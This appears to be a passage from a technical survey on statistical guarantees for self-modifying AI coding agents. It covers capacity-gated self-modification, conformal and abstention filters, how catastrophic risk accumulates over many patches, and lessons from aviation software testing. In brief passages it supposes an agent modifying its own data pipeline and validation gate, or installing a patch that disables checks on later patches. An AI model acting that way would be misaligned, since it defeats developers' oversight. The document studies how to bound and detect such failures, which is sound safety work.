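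Bounds on prompts are closer to what an agent with fixed weights needs. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for a prompt that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech. Their prior was the probability a language model gives to a prompt's text after a short introduction to the task. "Is this hate speech?" has a probability of about 1 in 37 million, which is high for a whole sentence. With 150 to 300 examples and 90% confidence, its error bound was 46.8%, and its test error was 11.2%. A longer prompt, tuned only for accuracy, had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but its wording was so improbable that its bound was 163%.

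Madras and colleagues more or less concede that a bound of 46.8% is of little use to someone who wants a reliable classifier. If a fixed prompt made 11 errors on 100 fresh examples, the exact binomial bound at the same confidence would be about 16%. More data helps a great deal. Madras and colleagues report that an earlier method by Akinwande and colleagues often gave bounds within a few percentage points of the test error, using datasets such as CIFAR-10 with about 10,000 examples.

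*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses training in which an automatic checker scores a model's whole response, much as the error judge scores a patch. Scoring whole responses removes the mismatch between tokens and programs, but judged tasks are far scarcer than tokens. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) gives a bound for learned judges that check reasoning step by step and are trained on labels from formal verification tools. The number of labelled examples grows as 1/ε², so halving the error ε takes about four times as many.

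For one fixed generator, a fresh test is nearly always the better choice. A bound computed from training data can be better if the class is small and known. Suppose the developers have 1,000 tasks. If they choose a prompt on 500 and get a clean run on the other 500, the bound is 0.60%. If they use all 1,000 for both choosing and testing, a clean run gives a bound below 0.60% when they started with fewer than 20 prompts. With 10 prompts the bound is 0.53%, and they have twice as many tasks to choose with.

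The bound is much looser for free-form patches. The agent's weights were fixed before the tasks arrived, so only the patch has to be described. But a patch that compresses to 500 bytes still takes 4,000 bits to describe, which gives a bound of 280% after 1,000 error-free tasks and 2.8% after 100,000.

### When the agent can enlarge the class

All these bounds need a class that the developers fix in advance, and a self-modifying agent may outgrow it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, ask when PAC guarantees still hold for such an agent. Like a Gödel machine, their agent changes itself only after proving that the change raises its utility. However, the proof concerns an immediate gain, and the utility may depend on performance on a finite set of examples. The agent can therefore correctly prove that a change raises its utility even when the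 change makes it worse at new tasks.

Many useful classes are infinite, so Wang and colleagues measure capacity mainly by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the models in a class can label in every possible way. Take classifiers that answer yes where a polynomial in one variable is positive and no elsewhere. A straight line changes sign at most once, so it can give any labels to two points but not to three. A polynomial of degree *k* can give any labels to up to *k* + 1 points. An agent that keeps raising the degree to fit its training examples can eventually match any labels on any finite set of distinct points, including random labels.

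The policy-reachable family contains every class that the agent could reach through a sequence of changes that its own decision rule would accept. Under the theorem, distribution-free learnability survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of these classes. If there is a limit, the standard bounds apply with that limit in place of the capacity of a single class. Otherwise, no sample size is enough for every class the agent can reach.

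The proof of the second half assumes that all the reachable classes fit inside one reference family with bounded capacity. Limiting each class separately wouldn't be enough. An agent could move among classes that each contain a single program, all with a VC dimension of zero, and settle on the program that has memorised the training data.

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule with two gates. Call the version now in use the incumbent and its proposed replacement the candidate. The rule installs the candidate only if it belongs to a reference family whose capacity is at most *K*, and if

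> candidate's validation error ≤ incumbent's validation error − (2ε_V + τ)

Here ε_V is a margin large enough that, with high probability, every model in the family has a validation error within ε_V of its true error. The factor of 2 is needed because both measurements may be off by that much. Each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. An agent that starts with an error rate of 10% and uses a τ of 0.5 percentage points can make at most 20 changes.

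This rule is attractive because the agent can reuse the same validation set for any number of proposals. The margin already covers every model in the family, so the probability of a false acceptance doesn't grow with the number of attempts. By contrast, a gate with an error budget, described in a later section, has to divide that budget among its tests.

In the experiment, an agent raised the degree of a polynomial classifier in steps, to a maximum of 30, using 150 training and 60 validation examples. Random flips had corrupted 35% of the labels. A policy that accepted any increase in capacity that didn't raise training loss ended with a test loss of 0.409. The two-gate rule stopped after a few changes and ended with a test loss of 0.350, about as low as any model could reach with that many flipped labels.

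The result supports the rule as a heuristic more than as a guarantee. The theorem does not specify a constant in ε_V. The experiment set it to 0.10, which makes ε_V about 0.075 with a capacity limit of 31. On 60 examples, the measured error of even a single model with a true error rate of 40% will be off by more than 0.075 almost a quarter of the time. With a constant of 1, the gate would reject everything, because it would require an improvement of at least 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The capacity limit also may not have mattered, since polynomials of degree 30 in one variable have a capacity of exactly 31.

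A software agent can also meet the bounded-capacity condition easily. If its software can take up at most a megabyte, it has a finite number of possible versions, which is enough for the theorem to apply. But by the formula for a clean run, a 1% bound that covers all of them requires about 550 million error-free tasks, so a useful limit on capacity would have to be far stricter. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking a proxy, such as the number of functions in a tool-using agent's library. Their proof requires the proxy to be an upper bound on capacity, and a count of functions isn't one if a single function can contain an arbitrarily long program.

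The guarantees also assume that training and validation examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The agent may collect more such examples, but the guarantees can fail if it selects them by their labels or by looking at the validation set. It also may not use the validation set to adjust the capacity limit or the margin. An agent that can modify its own data pipeline and gate could break all of these conditions with one change.

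## Conformal prediction for language model outputs

A held-out test bounds the error rate over everything a generator produces. If a tenth of its patches are wrong, a larger test only measures that rate more precisely. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, makes use of the fact that some outputs look more doubtful than others. Developers add a filter after the generator and use examples already judged for correctness to decide how strict it must be. Depending on the design, the filter returns several candidates instead of one, deletes doubtful parts of an answer, or withholds the answer. The guarantee applies to what the filter returns.

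### Setting a threshold by rank

Suppose the coding model writes five patches for each task, and a second model gives each patch a suspicion score, with low scores for patches that look right. The developers want to return every patch that scores at or below a threshold and have that set contain at least one correct patch 95% of the time. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) build filters of this kind for maths problems and trivia questions in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*.

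To find the threshold, the developers collect 999 tasks with judged patches, the calibration set. Each task gets a single score, which is the lowest suspicion score among its correct patches. A threshold at or above that score lets a correct patch through, and a lower one doesn't. For *n* calibration tasks and a permitted failure rate α, split conformal prediction uses

> threshold = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest calibration score

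where the brackets mean rounding up. With *n* = 999 and α = 0.05, this is the 950th smallest score.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 999 calibration tasks and the new task could change places without altering their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) review the standard argument in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. If all 1,000 scores are ranked from lowest to highest and there are no ties, the new task is equally likely to hold any rank. If it holds rank 950 or lower, at most 949 calibration scores lie below it, so the 950th calibration score lies above it and a correct patch gets through. If it holds rank 951 or higher, at least 950 calibration scores lie below it and the filter misses. The chance of success is therefore exactly 95%. For other values of *n* and α, rounding up can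 raise the chance above 1 − α, but by less than 1/(*n* + 1).

The guarantee holds even if the suspicion scores are poor, though poor scores make the sets larger. The developers must fix the scoring rule before they calibrate, so they split their data, training the scorer on one part and finding the threshold with the other. They also need the new task to come from the same source as the old ones, and the same generator to write the patches. Weighted conformal methods, online conformal methods and Conformal Policy Control loosen these conditions, as a later section describes.

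The 95% is an average over two random draws, the calibration set and the new task. In practice, developers calibrate once and use the same threshold on every later task. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage of that threshold follows a Beta(950, 50) distribution, which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Nine calibration sets in ten give coverage between 93.8% and 96.1%, and nearly half give less than 95%. Developers who want the two-level guarantee of a held-out test can use the 961st score instead of the 950th, which lets them be 95% confident that the coverage is at least 95%. This is the exact binomial bound again, since 38 of the 999 scores lie above the new threshold, and 38 failures in 999 trials give an upper bound of just under 5% on the failure rate.

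The filter can't return a correct patch that the model never wrote. If all five patches are wrong for 50 or more of the calibration tasks, those tasks have no finite score, so the 950th score in the ranking isn't finite either and no threshold can reach 95%. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, point out this limit on methods that rely on repeated sampling.

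### Sets, claims and abstentions

A set of candidates suits a person who can look through them. For code, the set can also be a program with gaps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) represent a program as a tree and cut off branches that the model was unsure about. The set is every program that could result from filling the gaps, and their method, RisCoSet, limits how often it contains no correct program. On MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, one version had a coverage target of 85.5% and achieved 88.5%, but it removed 71.8% of the tree's nodes, leaving most of the program for someone to fill in. With a target of 63%, it removed only 3.4%.

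For prose, the filter can delete individual claims, a method Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024 as conformal factuality. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Paris is the capital of France and dates from the 3rd century BC. A program splits the sentence into two claims and scores each for uncertainty. For each calibration answer, the developers find the lowest uncertainty score among its false claims. Keeping only claims that score below this would have removed every false one. With 999 calibration answers and an allowed failure rate of 5%, they take the 50th smallest of these scores and keep only claims that score no higher. By the same ranking argument, a new answer has a 95% chance of containing no false claims after filtering, though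 an answer that loses all its claims also counts as a success.

Deleting claims works for a biography, where one sentence can be removed without affecting the next. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, argue that it fails for reasoning, where a true statement may depend on a step that the filter has removed. Code has the same problem, because deleting a doubtful line usually breaks the program. So for an agent that installs its own patches, the most practical filter is abstention, which releases either the whole patch or nothing.

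None of these filters changes the generator's weights, prompts or tools, so it writes wrong patches as often as before. The filters withhold some of those patches, along with some correct ones. An error rate after filtering therefore means little without the share of outputs released, since a filter can avoid all errors by releasing nothing.

### Three error rates

Researchers use "5% error" for several different quantities. Suppose a filter handles 1,000 patches, withholds 900 and releases 100, of which 50 are wrong. The chance that it releases a wrong patch on any given task is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The chance that a released patch is wrong is 50%. The two are related by

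> Pr[wrong, given released] = Pr[released and wrong] / Pr[released]

A filter can reduce the chance of releasing a wrong patch by releasing fewer patches, without making the released ones more reliable. Someone deciding whether to install a released patch needs to know the probability that a patch is wrong given that it was released.

A filter that returns sets of answers has another error rate, the chance that a set contains no correct answer. A set of five patches counts as a success if one is correct, even if the other four would delete the user's files. If an agent picks one of the five at random, it can be wrong 81% of the time even when only 5% of sets contain no correct patch.

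An early abstention method by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues limits the chance that a model answers and is wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues aim to bound a more useful quantity, the chance that the model is right when it answers. They derive a lower bound from Bayes' rule, but they treat the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy. With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about two percentage points, so the bound needs an extra margin that they don't include. Over six datasets, their method was right on 75% of the questions it answered.

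### Withholding doubtful programs

Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Selective Code Generation for Functional Guarantees*, limit the false discovery rate, which is the chance that a released program is wrong. Their filter releases a program if the average log-probability that the model gave the program's tokens is above a cut-off. They choose the cut-off using a binomial bound like the one for held-out tests, and divide the permitted 10% chance of a false guarantee among the cut-offs they try.

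Their error judge compares each program with a reference solution. A fuzzer, a tool that generates varied inputs to explore different paths through a program, runs the reference solution and records at least 600 inputs and outputs per problem. A generated program counts as correct if it would match the reference on at least 65% of such inputs. The researchers repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of the data, with these average results:

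| Model and tasks | Target | Error without filter | Error among released | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1, APPS in C++ | 30% | 38.2% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4.1, APPS in Perl | 30% | 45.3% | 20.7% | 18.6% |

On APPS, a large set of programming problems, the filter roughly halved GPT-4o's error rate but withheld two-thirds of its programs. The error rate was below the target partly because the method sets aside five percentage points for mistakes by the judge. Without that allowance, the filter released 46.3% of programs with an average error rate of 28.0%, but the error rate exceeded 30% in more of the splits than the guarantee permits.

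In the HumanEval row, the filter withheld five programs in six even though the unfiltered model already met the target. The filter was probably stricter because HumanEval has only 164 problems, too few to show with the required confidence that the unfiltered model's error rate is low enough.

The 65% rule is so lenient that it would count a patch as correct even if it opened forbidden files on a third of its inputs. This leniency made little difference to the APPS result, since 22.7% of the released programs failed by the usual measure, which requires a program to pass every test. But the guarantee covers only the lenient definition. The method also needs a reference solution for every calibration problem, which developers have for programming exercises but seldom for an agent's changes to itself.

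Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, use a score that needs no reference solution. Valentin and colleagues, discussed earlier, measured how often sampled programs disagree, while Ravuri and Amarasinghe use agreement to decide when to abstain. For each task, they sampled 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku, and had GPT-4o write test inputs. They ran every program on every input and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. If the largest group held a big enough share of the 100 programs, the method returned a program from that group. Otherwise, it abstained.

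On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming tasks, about 65% of the unfiltered programs were wrong. At a setting that Ravuri and Amarasinghe describe as having 2% error, the filter returned programs for 36.8% of tasks. At a stricter setting, it returned programs for 15.6% of tasks and made no errors. These figures exclude seven tasks that allow more than one correct output, and including them lowers the share at the 2% setting to 31.1%.

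The 2% seems to be a share of all tasks, not of the programs returned. The filter returned programs for 33 of the 212 remaining tasks at the no-error setting and for 54 at a setting labelled 1%. If 33 was the most it could return without an error, at least one of the 54 programs was wrong, which is already 1.9% of them. The labels make sense only if the researchers divided by 212. In that case, up to four of the 78 programs returned at the 2% setting, or about 5%, may have been wrong.

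The error-free result is also weaker than it sounds. Even if the researchers had fixed the setting in advance, zero errors on 33 tasks would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 8.7%. They appear to have tuned the setting on the same tasks that they report. The paper does prove an exponentially small bound on the risk of overestimating how many of the model's programs agree, and that risk is small with 100 samples. But the bound does not limit the risk that the programs that agree are wrong.

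In 31 of the failures, the largest group of agreeing programs missed a constraint or used an invalid algorithm, and in another 52 the programs were too slow. On HumanEval, where the researchers used only GPT-4o's programs, four wrong answers passed the threshold, all because of misinterpretations of the task. Adding one clarifying sentence to each task fixed all four. Agreement is a good score for filtering programs, and developers could get a statistical guarantee by calibrating the filter's threshold on new tasks whose answers have been judged correct or incorrect.

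### Keeping the sound part of a chain of reasoning

Abstention throws away a whole answer because of one mistake near the end. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, keep the part before the mistake. Their method, CROP, scores each step of a written solution for risk and keeps all the steps up to the first one that exceeds a threshold. A failure is a kept portion that contains a wrong step. Raising the threshold can only lengthen the kept portion, so failures can only become more common as it rises. The method uses the highest threshold at which

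> (1 + number of failures among the calibration solutions) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration solutions and α = 0.05, conformal prediction allows up to 49 failures. By the ranking argument, the chance that a new solution fails is then at most 5%.

Cheung and colleagues tested CROP on six datasets that label each solution's steps or its first error. With a target of 5%, the failure rates on the six were between 4.3% and 5.1%. The share of steps kept varied much more:

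| Dataset | Steps kept |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 97.2% |
| PRM800K | 89.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.6% |
| ProcessBench | 46.7% |
| Math-Shepherd | 28.1% |
| PRMBench | 21.8% |

In PRMBench, 96.4% of the solutions contain an error, so the filter has to cut nearly all of them short. The researchers left out a set of Boolean logic problems because only 1.8% of its solutions contained an error. On that set, the filter met its 5% target without removing any steps. A low failure rate after filtering may therefore come from a generator that rarely makes errors and a filter that removes nothing.

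On Arithmetic and GSM8K, the filter let through a wrong step in roughly 30% to 38% of the solutions that contained one, so it is a weak detector of mistakes. This is consistent with the guarantee, because Cheung and colleagues control the chance, over all solutions, that the kept part contains an error, and most solutions contain no errors to begin with.

The kept steps also have to be completed. When the researchers gave them to four other models to finish, the final answers were more accurate than with the best alternative input in five of eight comparisons, by at most 5.5 percentage points. The guarantee doesn't cover these completions, so if an agent resumes a half-finished patch from a certified starting point, the result still has to be checked.

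### Common and rare requests

All the conformal guarantees so far are marginal, meaning that they average over requests. Suppose that 95% of an agent's tasks are routine bug fixes and 5% concern its permission checks. A filter that succeeds on 99% of the routine tasks and only 19% of the others has an overall coverage of

> 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.95

It meets a 95% target exactly but fails on four out of five of the tasks where a mistake could do the most damage.

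Real filters show milder versions of this. On Arithmetic and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), CROP's failure rate was 2.8% for solutions of two to five steps and 9.7% for those of ten or more. When Rubashevskii and colleagues used a single threshold to filter claims about inventions and landmarks, it was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks, although the average was right. In Ye and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, a single threshold had 95.1% coverage overall but 79.9% in the worst of five difficulty groups.

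The ideal would be a conditional guarantee, which holds for each request *x* separately:

> Pr[success, given that the request is x] ≥ 1 − α, for every x

No useful method can guarantee coverage for every request from a finite calibration set without assumptions about the distribution, because most requests never recur exactly. Vovk, Lei and Wasserman, and Foygel Barber and colleagues proved versions of this result between 2012 and 2021. Suppose the model is always wrong on a small cluster of similar requests that makes up one in a million of the total. A calibration set of 999 will almost certainly contain none of them, so the data look the same whether the cluster exists or not. A method that guarantees coverage everywhere, for any distribution, has to allow for such a cluster around every request. If it returns sets, they must be too large to be useful. If it abstains, the same reasoning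 shows that it can release an answer at most 5% of the time when α is 5%.

The result doesn't rule out guarantees for groups of requests common enough to have their own calibration examples. The simplest approach is to calibrate each group separately. In the example, about 50 of the 999 calibration tasks would concern permissions, and the group's threshold would be the 49th smallest of its 50 scores. The group's average coverage would be 96%, but it would vary more than before, and one calibration set in twenty would give less than 91%. With a 5% failure rate, a group needs at least 19 examples to have a threshold.

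Separate calibration requires groups that don't overlap, whereas a patch may concern both permissions and networking. Gibbs and colleagues allow overlaps by fitting one threshold that varies with the request. For a collection of groups fixed in advance, they prove that coverage in each one is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most

> number of groups / ( (n + 1) × the group's share of requests )

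With two groups and 999 examples, coverage for the 5% group would be between 95% and 99%. The method also allows smoother variations, such as a threshold that changes with a task's estimated difficulty.

Ye and colleagues apply this to language models. On GSM8K, replacing a single threshold with one that varied with difficulty raised coverage in the worst group from 79.9% to 88.5%, still short of 95%, and cut the average set from 4.7 answers to 2.4, out of a possible five. The theorem guarantees coverage under smooth reweightings by difficulty, which do not include the five groups in the evaluation. A much simpler rule, returning only the best-scoring answer, gave 96.4% coverage overall and 86.5% in the worst group. The single conformal threshold probably needed such large sets because a given score meant different things on easy and hard problems.

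Developers have to choose the groups before calibrating, and the filter must be able to identify a request's group before anyone has judged the output. Developers can therefore use "patches that edit the permission checks" as a group, if they think of it and have enough examples, but not "solutions that contain an error". If an agent starts making a new kind of change to itself, developers have no calibration examples of that kind and can't set a separate threshold for it.

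## Rare failures and long sequences of modifications

An error rate of 1% may be acceptable for a coding assistant whose patches people review. But an agent that installs its own patches could make thousands of them, and the more it makes, the lower the error rate its developers need.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that each change has a probability ε of causing a disaster and that changes fail independently. Then *N* changes all succeed with probability

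> (1 − ε)^N

If ε is 10^−4 and the agent makes 10,000 changes, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster. After 100,000 changes, a disaster is almost certain.

The argument assumes that a disaster is permanent. If the developers can notice a bad patch and undo it, an ε of 10^−4 means undoing one patch in 10,000 on average, which most would accept. So the argument matters mainly for failures that nobody can reverse, such as a patch that disables the checks on later patches.

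It also assumes that failures are independent, but even if they aren't, the chance of at least one failure is at most *N*ε, so a small enough ε is always sufficient. This chance can be as low as ε if all the failures have the same cause, because then either every change fails or none does.

The third premise is that ε doesn't shrink. Let ε_i be the chance that change *i* fails, given that all the earlier ones succeeded. The probability of getting through *N* changes is then exactly

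> (1 − ε_1) × (1 − ε_2) × … × (1 − ε_N)

with no assumption of independence. If the ε_i never fall below some fixed positive number, this product approaches zero as the sequence grows. But if they are 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, the total risk stays below 1% forever. A later section uses sums of this kind to set an error budget.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Steinhardt

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, used these conditional chances to argue that testing, such as measuring average fitness on a set of problems, is unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic. His example was a change to code that affects how the system represents or interprets its goals. The post announced a draft paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about agents that approve the construction of similar agents. The aim was to avoid "a significant conditionally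 independent component" of catastrophic risk at each self-modification.

Risk accumulates differently across proofs because they share their axioms. If there is a 0.1% chance that the axioms are false, the total risk from that source is still 0.1% after 10,000 proofs, while 10,000 independent risks of 0.1% would make failure almost certain. Yudkowsky claimed this advantage only for certain kinds of modification at some stages of development, and expected early self-modification to take place inside a computer chip, which is close to deterministic. The advantage is also smaller if every patch needs its own specification, since each new specification could be wrong.

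In the comments, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected that many statistical methods produce essentially proofs, such as a bound of 10^−100 on the probability that a failure exists, and asked why that would not be enough. Yudkowsky asked what test could give such a number for a generic problem without trying 10^100 examples. He added that even then, the guarantee would be only as strong as the belief that the examples came from exactly the distribution the system would meet in the world, "down to the 100th decimal place".

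Steinhardt replied that the number of samples needed depends on the guarantee. A tester can show with confidence that high that two averages differ by at most 0.01, using far fewer samples. Steinhardt also argued that a problem with no structure for statistics to use has none for proofs either. Yudkowsky would accept a failure probability of 10^−100 per modification from any source, including statistical techniques "whose assumptions are true", but expected the assumptions to be the obstacle. Another commenter pointed out that even a deterministic theorem prover fails far more often than that when run on real hardware.

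Steinhardt also questioned whether risk has to accumulate at all, and suggested using a supermartingale. This is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is never higher than its present value. Benja Fallenstein explained the idea with its mirror image, in which the expected value never falls. Imagine a civilisation that controls a share *X* of the universe's resources, between 0 and 1, and can never recover if *X* reaches 0. Suppose it finds a strategy under which its expected future share is always at least its present share. Because *X* can't exceed 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is above 0. Hence

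> Pr[the civilisation survives] ≥ its present share

at any later time. A civilisation that starts with 99% of the resources has at least a 99% chance of surviving, however long it lasts. For an AI system, some measure of quality would replace the share of resources, with catastrophe at 0.

Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, because it doesn't explain how to find such a strategy. Steinhardt thought the restatement was useful because it suggests combining the risk to humanity and the system's remaining ignorance into one quantity, and taking only actions that don't raise its expected value. Yudkowsky couldn't see where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from. He thought testing couldn't provide them unless the examples were independent draws from one distribution, because otherwise "every context shift breaks the guarantee". Steinhardt answered that not all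 statistical tests need that assumption.

The proposal doesn't refute the accumulation argument, because it fails if ε is constant. If each change has a probability ε of sending the quality measure to 0, the measure must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ε) after each success to keep its expected value level. Starting from 0.99 with an ε of 10^−4, it reaches its maximum of 1 after about 100 changes. To continue, the agent must make later changes safer than earlier ones. Fallenstein was right that the mathematics doesn't include a way to do this, although Steinhardt's idea of balancing risks against information that reduces future risks is a reasonable place to look.

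### Confidence and error rate

Much of the disagreement about 10^−100 comes from treating two numbers as one. Turned round, the formula for an error-free test gives the approximate sample size for a bound of ε with confidence 1 − δ:

> n = ln(1/δ) / ε

Making the bound on the error rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Very high confidence takes only moderately more testing, because the number of trials depends on confidence only through a logarithm.

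| Confidence | Bound of 1% | Bound of 10^−5 | Bound of 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 300,000 | 3 billion |
| 1 − 10^−9 | 2,100 | 2.1 million | 21 billion |
| 1 − 10^−100 | 23,000 | 23 million | 230 billion |

Steinhardt was right about confidence, since by Hoeffding's inequality about 1.15 million independent samples are enough to estimate a mean score to within 0.01 with confidence 1 − 10^−100. But if the score is the share of patches that work, an uncertainty of 0.01 still allows a failure rate of 1%. Yudkowsky was also right about the failure rate, because showing by testing that it is below 10^−100 takes more than 10^100 trials without a failure.

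Yudkowsky did allow an exception for some mathematical problems, where each trial has an independent 50% chance of revealing that an object lacks a property. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers works in a similar way. A theorem guarantees that every non-prime fails at least three-quarters of the possible rounds, so a non-prime passes 167 random rounds with probability below 10^−100. This probability is a δ and not an ε, because it is the chance that the test is misleading about one particular number. No such theorem exists for patches, and a bad patch may fail on only one input in a billion.

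### The cost of certifying 1,000 patches

Suppose the developers of the coding agent want to let it install 1,000 patches, with at most a 1% chance that any of them is disastrous. If ε is the chance that a single patch is disastrous, solving (1 − ε)^1,000 = 0.99 gives an ε of about 10^−5. By the rule of three, the developers need to judge about 300,000 patches without finding a disastrous one.

This assumes that the generator never changes, but each installed patch produces a new generator. If the developers certify the generator again after every patch, they have 1,000 chances of getting a false bound. To keep their overall confidence at 95%, they can allow each test only a 0.005% chance of error. Each test then requires about 990,000 test patches, and the whole sequence requires about 990 million.

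The generator also has to pass the test, and one with a true error rate of 10^−5 has only a 5% chance of producing 300,000 patches without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 of the larger tests, it would need an error rate of about 10^−10, which is 100,000 times lower than the bound the developers want to establish. They could design tests that allow a few failures, but these would require even more patches.

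If an engineer takes four hours to judge a patch, 300,000 judgements take about 600 working years. An automatic judge that takes one second per patch could judge all 990 million in under 12 days on 1,000 machines. But the developers could also run a judge that fast on every real patch, and they would still need a slower, better one to measure what it misses.

### Flight software

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago. Civil airliners are commonly required to have fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the system may be one of many on each aircraft.

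Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what it would take to test for a failure probability of 10^−9 on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10^10 hours on average before it fails. The expected time until the first failure depends on how many copies run at once:

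| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Developers can rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system, and a test that stops at the first failure gives a very imprecise estimate.

Butler and Finelli used six programs from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how the error rate falls as engineers remove bugs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first and sixth bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take an expected 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the expected time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Developers who extrapolated from improvements in their agent's patches to very low error rates would face the same difficulty,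 and they would also have to assume that no patch reverses the trend.

The calculation has one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that handles an input a day needs 1.32 years and one that handles an input a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli exclude these slow systems because they aren't real-time. But an agent that installs one patch a day is also slow, and its developers may be able to generate and judge test patches much faster than one a day. However, if a patch adds a file handler that receives ten requests a second, showing that the handler almost never fails is as hard as showing the same for a flight computer.

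Another approach is to combine several unreliable parts. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system fails on about three inputs in 10^12. At one input a second, its chance of failing in an hour is about 10^−8. Without independence, that chance could be as high as about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and there were many more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so even versions written with no contact between the teams tend to fail on the same ones. Three language models that vote on a patch probably have this problem too, especially if they trained on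 similar data.

Testing can't easily rule out rare joint failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would most likely produce no joint failures. Anyone who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate several hundred times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer should believe after a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the system will run for a further time *t* is

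> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This probability is 50% when *t* equals *t*₀. If we count patches instead of hours, 1,000 good patches in a row imply a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will all be good, and a 99% chance only for the next ten. An observer with a more favourable prior opinion will reach a more favourable conclusion, but mainly because of that opinion. For example, someone who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours must have more or less believed it before the test.

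The formula applies only if the system stays the same. A bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount, so Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. If an agent patches itself every day, each version gets at most a day of actual use.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, about twenty years after their original paper, and found its basic message still valid. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to the software that runs the tests and the oracle that judges the results. They would now put more emphasis on confidence in the assumptions behind a claim. This seems the right way to treat a confidence of 1 − 10^−100, which is correct if the assumptions hold, because the chance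 of a bug in the test software is far larger than 10^−100. They also suggest that evidence of good development practice bears on the probability that software has no faults at all, which a later section discusses. They reject the fixed limits others attributed to them, such as a failure probability of 10^−4, because what a test can establish depends on the system and the evidence available.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

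A failure-free test records only that each output didn't fail. Several newer methods also use information such as how close an output came to failing or what happened inside the model. They can estimate much lower probabilities from the same number of samples, but only by adding assumptions.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compare two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution *q* that makes the failure common, then corrects for having done so. If *p* is the original distribution, each failure on an input *x* counts for

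> p(x) / q(x)

instead of 1. Suppose one task in 100,000 involves symbolic links, and the developers suspect that these are the only tasks on which the agent writes disastrous patches. They build a test of 1,000 tasks in which half involve symbolic links, and 100 of those patches are disastrous. Each counts for 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00002/1,000, or two in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 tasks to find a single failure.

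The estimate is good only if the developers searched the kinds of task where the agent fails. If the agent also writes disastrous patches for another rare kind of task that the test hardly ever includes, the estimate will probably be too low, and the results will give no sign of it. A search that finds no failures gives an estimate of zero, which isn't an upper bound on the true rate.

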